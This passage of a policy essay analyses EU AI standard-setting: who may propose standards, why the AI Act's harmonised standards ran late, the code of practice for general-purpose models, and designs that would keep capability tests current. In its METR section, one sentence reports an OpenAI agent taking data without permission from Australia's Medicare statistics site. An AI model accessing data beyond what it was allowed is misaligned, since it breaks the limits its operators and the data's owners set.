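Giving a standard-setting body the sole right to propose standards may stop governments from weakening a standard under pressure, keep the parts of a technical text consistent, and give the body a reason to do research. Only some remedies for the democratic weakness of this arrangement preserve these advantages.

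Publishing drafts, comments and reasons is the least burdensome option. National standards bodies already put draft European standards out for public comment. The committee could also publish its reason for rejecting each substantial comment, along with the commenter's employer or client. Experts might speak less frankly if every remark became public, but the committee can give reasons without publishing a transcript. In *Meroni*, the Court of Justice already treated the duty to give reasons as one that an institution should not escape by delegating.

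Funded seats change who writes the text of a standard, but the standard-setting body keeps its exclusive right. The EU gives the four recognised organisations a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The trade unions receive €366,000. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants adequate funding for such groups. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) asks for stronger representation of small firms than the Commission's proposal offers.

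Political decisions can threaten seats that depend on public money. EEB's *No evidence of a scandal* (2026), a statement from a network of environmental groups with an interest in the outcome, reports that a working group of the European Parliament recommended restricting civil society funding in November 2026. A fixed levy on the companies that use the standards would be harder to cut in an annual budget.

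A legislative veto gives elected politicians a yes-or-no vote after the overseer's, but it cannot make the standard-setting body propose anything. Parliament and the Council already have such a veto over many of the Commission's detailed rules. For harmonised standards, Parliament and the member states can only object, and the Commission decides. In the seven-state example, the status quo is 24, and a body that wants 70 gets 56 adopted. A legislature that wants 35 would accept nothing above 46, so the body would have to lower its draft by 10 points, but a legislature that wants 40 or more would accept 56 and the veto would change nothing.

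Sunset clauses, which make a standard lapse after a fixed period, strengthen a body that has the exclusive right to propose standards, even though they sound democratic. In the same example, expiry raised the body's result from 56 to 70. It would be better to let the exclusive right lapse and keep the standards in force. A body that needed governments to renew that right by vote every five years would have a reason to listen to them. But governments could threaten to withhold the vote just after one of their companies had failed a test, so the date should be fixed well in advance and renewal should not be tied to any particular standard.

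Citizens' panels suit questions that experts cannot answer, such as how the bank should distribute its errors. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly chosen EU citizens gave the Commission 23 recommendations on democracy in November 2026, after three sessions over three months. AI was among their topics. If 60% of such a panel preferred one option, support among people like them would be roughly 52% to 68%, allowing for random error.

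A panel could set the goal before drafting began, without changing the body's right to propose. It would give people a say, though not the kind Follesdal and Hix want, because a panel has no opposition and voters cannot remove it. Whoever convenes the panel also chooses its question, which is another form of agenda-setting power.

Letting outsiders force a proposal does the most to loosen a body's control of its agenda. In the weakest version, the body only has to answer. Under the European Citizens' Initiative, a million people can ask the Commission to propose a law, and it may refuse if it gives reasons. In the United States, anyone can petition a federal agency for a rule, and courts can review a refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court found that the Environmental Protection Agency had given inadequate reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars.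 In Switzerland, 100,000 voters can put their own constitutional amendment to a national ballot, and parliament may offer a counter-proposal.

If states could put any rival text to the vote, the body would lose its exclusive right to propose, and the seven states would settle on 40. A narrower right, covering only texts that tighten a standard, would let the states move from 24 to 40 even if the body refused to act. If several governments later wanted to drop back to 24 because their companies were losing ground, they could not propose it, and a body that cared about safety would not. The narrower right keeps this protection against weakening, but the body could no longer push the standard to 56, since state 40 could reject that draft and propose 40 itself. A mistaken standard would also stay in place until the body agreed to correct it.

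| Remedy | Result in the example, if the body wants 70 | Sole right to propose |
|---|---|---|
| Published drafts and reasons | 56, unless criticism changes minds | Kept |
| Funded seats | 56, unless new members change the body's aims | Kept |
| Legislative veto | 46 if the legislature wants 35, otherwise 56 if it wants 40 or more | Kept |
| Each standard expires | 70 | Kept, and stronger |
| The exclusive right expires | 40 if nobody renews it | Kept only by renewal |
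| Citizens' panel sets the goal | Depends on whether the body must follow it | Kept |
| Outsiders may propose stricter texts | 40 | Kept for weakening a standard |
| Outsiders may propose any text | 40 | Lost |

The best combination for AI would start with publishing reasons and affiliations, put the few questions of acceptable harm to a panel or a legislative vote, and let outsiders propose only stricter texts. That right to propose is the hardest part to justify if the standard that would be best for everyone is much stricter than most governments want, because the body would lose its means of reaching that standard.

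### What would settle the dispute

One court case could settle the legal question about minutes and membership. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for these papers in May 2025. The Commission answered that it did not hold them, although some of its officials can log in to the platform where they are stored. The group never asked the Commission to review that answer, which EU law normally requires before a lawsuit. Another applicant could take that step and then sue, but the judges might rule only on whether the Commission "holds" a file its staff can read.

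The complaint about large firms needs better evidence than a count of members. Researchers could have coders mark whether each comment on a few AI drafts would tighten or loosen the text, without knowing who submitted it, and then compare how often the committee accepted comments from companies, consultants and civil society. The critics would have a strong case if the committee accepted loosening comments from companies far more often than equally well-argued ones from others. If the source made little difference, the Commission would have better grounds for trusting the process. CEN and CENELEC would first have to release the comments and the commenters' affiliations.

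A third test could compare the committee's choices with the public's. Two randomly chosen panels could receive the committee's evidence on a question like the bank's, hear advocates for each option, and choose a limit on bias without knowing the committee's. If the panels disagreed with each other as much as with the committee, their choices would be weak evidence of what the public wants. If they agreed on a much stricter limit than the committee's, it would be hard to defend the committee's limit as a technical finding. If the panels and the committee agreed, that would support Majone on that question, but Follesdal and Hix could still ask how voters would replace the committee if its next answer differed from the public's.

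## Whether standard-making can keep pace with AI

Publishing reasons, funding seats and convening panels would take time, and Europe's AI standards were late even without these steps. Companies had counted on those standards to show that they complied with the AI Act. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Without standards, legal duties may start late because nobody is sure how to meet them. Even when a standard is published, it may contain a test that no longer suits newer models.

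### From the first request to the first standard

The table follows the European Parliament's timeline of the AI Act and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Dates for particular standards come from CEN, CENELEC and Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for AI standards by April 2025 |
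| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission renews the request, with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| 31 August 2025 | They miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the duties for high-risk systems |
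| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 takes effect and postpones the duties |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274 |

The Commission made its first request 14 months before the AI Act had a final text, so the experts began drafting standards for a proposal that lawmakers were still changing. When the Commission set the second deadline, it was only ten weeks away. CEN-CENELEC had already said in April that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*), so the new deadline was unlikely to make people work faster.

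The standards bodies then changed their own procedures. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request, even those that met a market need, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October they asked for the small drafting group described earlier and allowed a draft that is approved at public enquiry to skip the final vote. CEN and CENELEC said that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. A country that wants one clause changed in such a draft can therefore only vote against the whole text or wait.

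Several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast track also came too late to prevent a postponement of the rules for high-risk systems. In Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union said it postponed them mainly because the standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Faster standards alone might therefore not have prevented the delay. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

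As of October 2026, only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request had a harmonised standard. The other nine were risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies. Drafts exist for most of these. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the drafts in July as still in development.

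The schedule kept slipping after the speed-up. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the risk management group hoped to finish its draft by mid-December 2025, but the draft went out for enquiry only in May 2026, the date on CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). To save time, the group had also planned to leave contributions to a catalogue of AI risks until 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first postponed duties begin. Officials are preparing guidelines in case standards are still missing by then (CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*).

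### AI over the same months

METR, the AI evaluation group, measures models by the longest software tasks they can complete about half the time, judging length by how long a skilled person would need. It estimated about five minutes for GPT-4, the leading public model when the Commission made its first request. It estimated about two hours and 17 minutes, or 27 times as long, for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the month of the second missed deadline. These estimates have wide margins of error, and skill at software is only a rough guide to danger, but later models have scored much higher. CEN and CENELEC adopted their quality management standard 24 days after an OpenAI agent took data without permission from Australia's Medicare statistics site.

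How much the delay matters depends on the kind of standard. EN 18286 covers how a company governs, documents and controls its AI systems over their lifetime, and CEN-CENELEC ties it mainly to Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. A company needs good records whether its system can work alone for five minutes or for a day, so a standard written in 2023 would still have made sense in 2026.

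The cyberattack test in the running example would have aged much faster. Suppose it had been written in 2023 with hacking tasks that take a skilled person five minutes to an hour. If models' hacking ability grew at roughly the rate METR measured for software tasks, the leading models of 2025 would have solved nearly all of them, and the test could no longer have distinguished a moderately capable model from a very dangerous one. The EU has not yet tried to write a harmonised standard of this kind.

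### Would a sole proposer have been faster?

CEN and CENELEC already come close to having the sole right to propose standards. Only the recognised European standards bodies can write harmonised standards, and the Commission may write common specifications only if they fail. The delay in their AI standards is therefore evidence that an exclusive right doesn't by itself make a body fast. A body with its own paid staff and a director who can settle arguments is more likely to be fast, but that depends on which causes of the delay it would remove.

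The standards committee explained the delay in slides that EU member states received in September 2025 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. At the committee's November meeting, the Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

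Consensus is the cause of delay that a director could remove most easily. In December the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft, according to ETUC. At half an hour each, those would take more than 200 hours of meetings. A director with good advisers might decide them all in a fortnight, but the people who lost those arguments would still object, and might persuade the overseer to refuse the text or companies to ignore it. The small drafting group was a limited version of this approach, and several key participants publicly opposed it as soon as it began (MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025)). The boards wanted every requested standard ready by the end of 2026, but in October that already looked out of reach for most of them.

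The committee is short of experts even though it drew hundreds of them, because few people know machine learning, EU law and standards drafting well, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay experts for their time. Public money covers some of that time. According to the European Commission, one programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts on digital standards of all kinds, which is less than €8,000 each on average. A body with a large budget could employ people with these skills full time, but governments could also pay them to work for CEN and CENELEC. The shortage is therefore a stronger argument for more funding than for an exclusive right to propose standards.

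Disputes over rights would still arise under a director, though they might end sooner. The committee's planned standard on bias covered bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", as ETUC summarised it. A bank could satisfy that definition even if the customers it rejected strongly disagreed about what was unwanted. One official could settle the wording quickly, but only by making a political choice on behalf of everyone the system would be used to judge.

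No standard-setting procedure can solve the problem of immature measurement methods. If nobody knows how to test reliably whether a model will deceive its users, a body with the sole power to propose standards can either wait, which leaves the status quo in place, or turn a weak test into a rule. Several competing standard-writers would have an advantage because they could try different tests.

The overseer can also cause delay. The Commission reviewed the draft on cybersecurity in late 2025 and found that it did not yet qualify as a harmonised standard, so the drafting team rewrote much of it. Early review probably saves time overall, since the Commission says late checks used to end in rejections. A staffed body would face the same review unless its overseer trusted its work without checking it.

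### One queue or several

A single body can also become a bottleneck, since every standard has to pass through it. Queueing theory gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose requests for standards arrive at random, 3.6 a year on average, and a body can finish 4 a year, working on one at a time. If the work on each varies randomly in length, the average time from request to finished text is 1 ÷ (4 − 3.6), or two and a half years. The body can keep up on average, but it has little spare capacity to catch up after a difficult project. If faster AI progress raises requests to 3.8 a year, the average time doubles to five years.

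Splitting the 3.6 requests a year evenly between two such bodies would cut the average time to finish one to about five and a half months. A single body with both staffs, able to finish 8 a year, would average under three months, because neither team would sit idle while the other had a backlog. Doubling a drafting team rarely doubles its speed, so the real gain from merging would be smaller. Still, the queue in this example comes from a shortage of capacity, and a well-funded sole proposer need not be slower than several small ones.

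An exclusive right does harm when the body that holds it stops accepting new proposals. Under the pause of 30 September 2025, for example, a national standards body that wanted CEN and CENELEC to start work on the cyberattack test would have had to wait, because the Commission's request doesn't cover general-purpose models. It could have gone to ISO and IEC instead, but a worldwide exclusive right would have removed that option.

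### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU used a voluntary code of practice instead of a standard. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the legal duties of the models' developers began on 2 August. The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, to write it. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The Commission judged the code adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

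The chairs cut the text from 18 commitments in the third draft to 12 in the final version. They also changed which risks it covers. The third draft made it optional for developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, and members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final code tells developers to consider these risks when they look for dangers, but it automatically covers only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

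Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Copyright holders thought the code protected them too weakly. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the chairs had held separate workshops for the model developers, while most other participants had to make their case in writing or in large online meetings.

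The chairs had something close to a sole right to propose. They drafted the text, the other participants could comment but not vote on it, and each company could then accept or refuse it. A company could also accept one chapter without the others, as xAI did. The chairs had less power than a sole proposer has when a majority can bind every state, because a text that the leading developers found intolerable would have had no signatories. The procedure saved a great deal of time, since 1,000 people did not have to reach consensus.

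The code has less legal force than a standard. Developers who sign can rely on it to show that they meet their duties, but they get no presumption of conformity. Regulation 2026/1744 also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. Companies therefore gave up little by signing, and a group drafting binding rules would probably have met more resistance. The code is evidence that a small group can write a usable text on frontier AI in nine months, but it is weaker evidence that such a group could get a binding text adopted that quickly.

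Speed also left some of the wording unclear. Under Commitment 8, developers are to decide who in the company is responsible for managing serious risks, with the work divided into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which aims to explain how developers should interpret the commitment, came out on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the chairs finished. It draws on legal analysis and practice in other dangerous industries to give a detailed checklist for the part on the four roles, which it finds most in need of clarification. Clarifying a text after companies have begun to use it is reasonable, and having the text early gave them a common starting point much sooner than a standard would have.

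Under the code, a company that signs must assess whether its model could help with serious cyberattacks, but it sets its own limits for acceptable risk and chooses much of the testing. The chairs finished quickly partly because they did not have to agree on the tasks and the pass mark for a cyberattack test, which would be the hardest parts to write and the first to go out of date.

### How long other industries take

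European AI standards look slow compared with the pace of AI development but ordinary compared with other safety rules. ICAO, the aviation body, has put the average time from first proposal to adoption of a standard at about two years. Putting a standard into effect can take longer than drafting it. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, ICAO's Council took 20 months to adopt a standard for tracking aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes, then gave airlines three more years to apply it. The American rule on cyber risks in equipment that utilities buy, which FERC ordered in July 2016, followed a similar course.

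| Rule | Start of the process | Adoption or approval | Date the duties applied | Months from start to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft tracking | March 2014 | November 2015 | November 2018 | 56 |
| Cyber risks in utilities' purchases | July 2016 | October 2018 | October 2020 | 50 |
| Quality management for high-risk AI in the EU | May 2023 | July 2026 | December 2027, as planned | 54 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | September 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 | 10 |

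The comparison is loose because three of the rows concern binding duties or standards that support them, while the code is voluntary. It also makes the European committee look better than its missed deadlines do. Four or five years is tolerable in aviation because an airliner's design changes little in that time and airlines need that long to fit equipment. A developer can often change a model's safeguards within weeks, so an AI rule should need a shorter introduction period. Tacit acceptance, which treats governments' silence as consent, would shorten the wait for ratification but not the drafting.

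### Designs for speed

The most common proposal is to fix the goals in law and put the technical details in an annex that officials can change quickly. The AI Act already sets essential requirements in law and leaves the detail to standards, but its duties were delayed because those standards were missing. Officials can update a detail fastest when it is a single number. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the Commission can change that figure without a new law. A test method takes far longer to write. Officials can also use the annex to settle political questions without much notice. For example, lowering the threshold on the cyberattack test from 50% to 5% could stop most releases without changing the goal set in law.

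Emergency rules that lapse, such as the 30-day changes in the draft superintelligence treaty, let a body act before it has finished consulting, but they leave a gap in protection if the permanent rule isn't ready in time. In June 2021 the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued emergency rules to protect health workers from Covid-19. By law, OSHA was expected to issue a permanent rule within six months, but it had none ready, and in December it withdrew most of the emergency rules during a new wave of infections. The draft treaty would allow emergency changes to be reissued endlessly. A limit of one renewal would prevent this, but would occasionally leave a gap in protection.

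Automatic review dates guard against neglect, but the five years that standards bodies normally allow between reviews is much too long for capability tests. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of task a model can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows about 380-fold in five years and a little over threefold in one. With short intervals, however, the few people able to write new tests would spend much of their time reviewing old ones. A committee short of time can also reconfirm a standard with little scrutiny, which makes an outdated standard appear current. A standard should not expire automatically at its review date, because expiry would give more power to anyone with the sole right to propose a replacement.

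A deadline for a technical body can include a default, which sets what happens if the body is late. In Europe the default was that the duties would begin without standards, and lawmakers disliked that so much that they moved the date. A default works only if people are prepared to accept it. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that the tools were ready, or at a cut-off date. That would have rewarded delay up to the cut-off, because a committee with many company experts could have postponed those companies' obligations by working slowly.

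The default also becomes the status quo, so the proposer's power depends on it. If the seven states agree in advance that 40 will apply when the body is late, the body cannot move them away from 40, because no other text can win a majority against it. But somebody has to write the default before the expert body has done its work, so it would probably have to be crude, such as a rule that no frontier model may go on sale until an outside evaluator has examined it.

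Standards that require outcomes instead of methods go out of date more slowly. A rule that a model must not help a novice break into a hospital's network stays meaningful however the model works. The Commission's request for high-risk systems partly takes this approach, describing harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based. However, it is hard to prove that a model meets an outcome standard when the harm is rare. If a model causes no harm in 300 independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, as long as the trials resemble real use. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without harm. For rare catastrophes, an outcome standard therefore soon has to specify which methods count as evidence, and those methods go out of date too.

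Hassabis wants tests to be secret and to change often so that developers cannot train models on the answers, but such tests also make it harder for outsiders to notice a bad test. The Court of Justice has ruled that people must be able to read harmonised standards, which would make full secrecy awkward in Europe, though a body could publish its criteria and keep the particular tasks secret. Frequent change would also let a company keep resubmitting a borderline model until it got lucky. If the model has a 30% chance of passing any one version, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five. The body could count all attempts together instead of only the best. It could also publish each set of tasks after retiring it, so that outsiders could check whether the test had measured what it was supposed to.

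The most promising design for the cyberattack test combines a goal that governments adopt by vote, secret tasks that the technical body replaces every few months, and a default that applies if the body fails to replace them. The body could then change the tasks without a new vote, but a change to the pass mark would go back to the overseer because the pass mark determines how much risk people face. This design doesn't require giving the body an exclusive right to propose the goal.

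### How to tell whether standards are keeping up

The most useful missing figure is how long a test stays useful. Researchers could measure this by giving each new model a hacking test and also having it attack a realistic copy of a company's network. The test stops being useful when its scores no longer predict which models succeed in the attack. Suppose that happens 18 months after the test's designers choose the tasks, and that the test takes 12 of those months to gain legal force. Each version is then both in force and useful for only six months, so the standards body must start a new one every six months and will always have two in progress. If gaining legal force takes 18 months or longer, every version is obsolete by the time it takes effect, whoever holds the right to propose standards. If it takes three months, one new version every 15 months is enough.

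Governments could test whether the proposer matters by asking two teams to write the same standard at the same time, one a consensus committee with paid experts and the other a small staff under a director. Reviewers who did not know which team had written which text would judge both for technical quality, and the organisers would record how long each team took and how many companies used its standard. If the committee kept up once its members were paid, the main problem was money, but if the staff finished much sooner with an equally good text, it was the need for consensus. Neither result would show that only the faster team should be allowed to propose standards.

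The European process will provide a cheaper, less controlled test in 2027. The Commission must decide by 28 February whether to extend its request, and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December. If most of the nine missing subjects have a harmonised standard by the autumn, the committee will have managed to support one difficult law, late but without a second postponement. If the EU postpones the duties again, or companies have to rely on the Commission's fallback guidelines, there will be a much stronger case for a different kind of drafting body, at least for standards on how companies manage their systems. Neither outcome would be much evidence about standards for testing frontier models, which the Commission has not yet requested.
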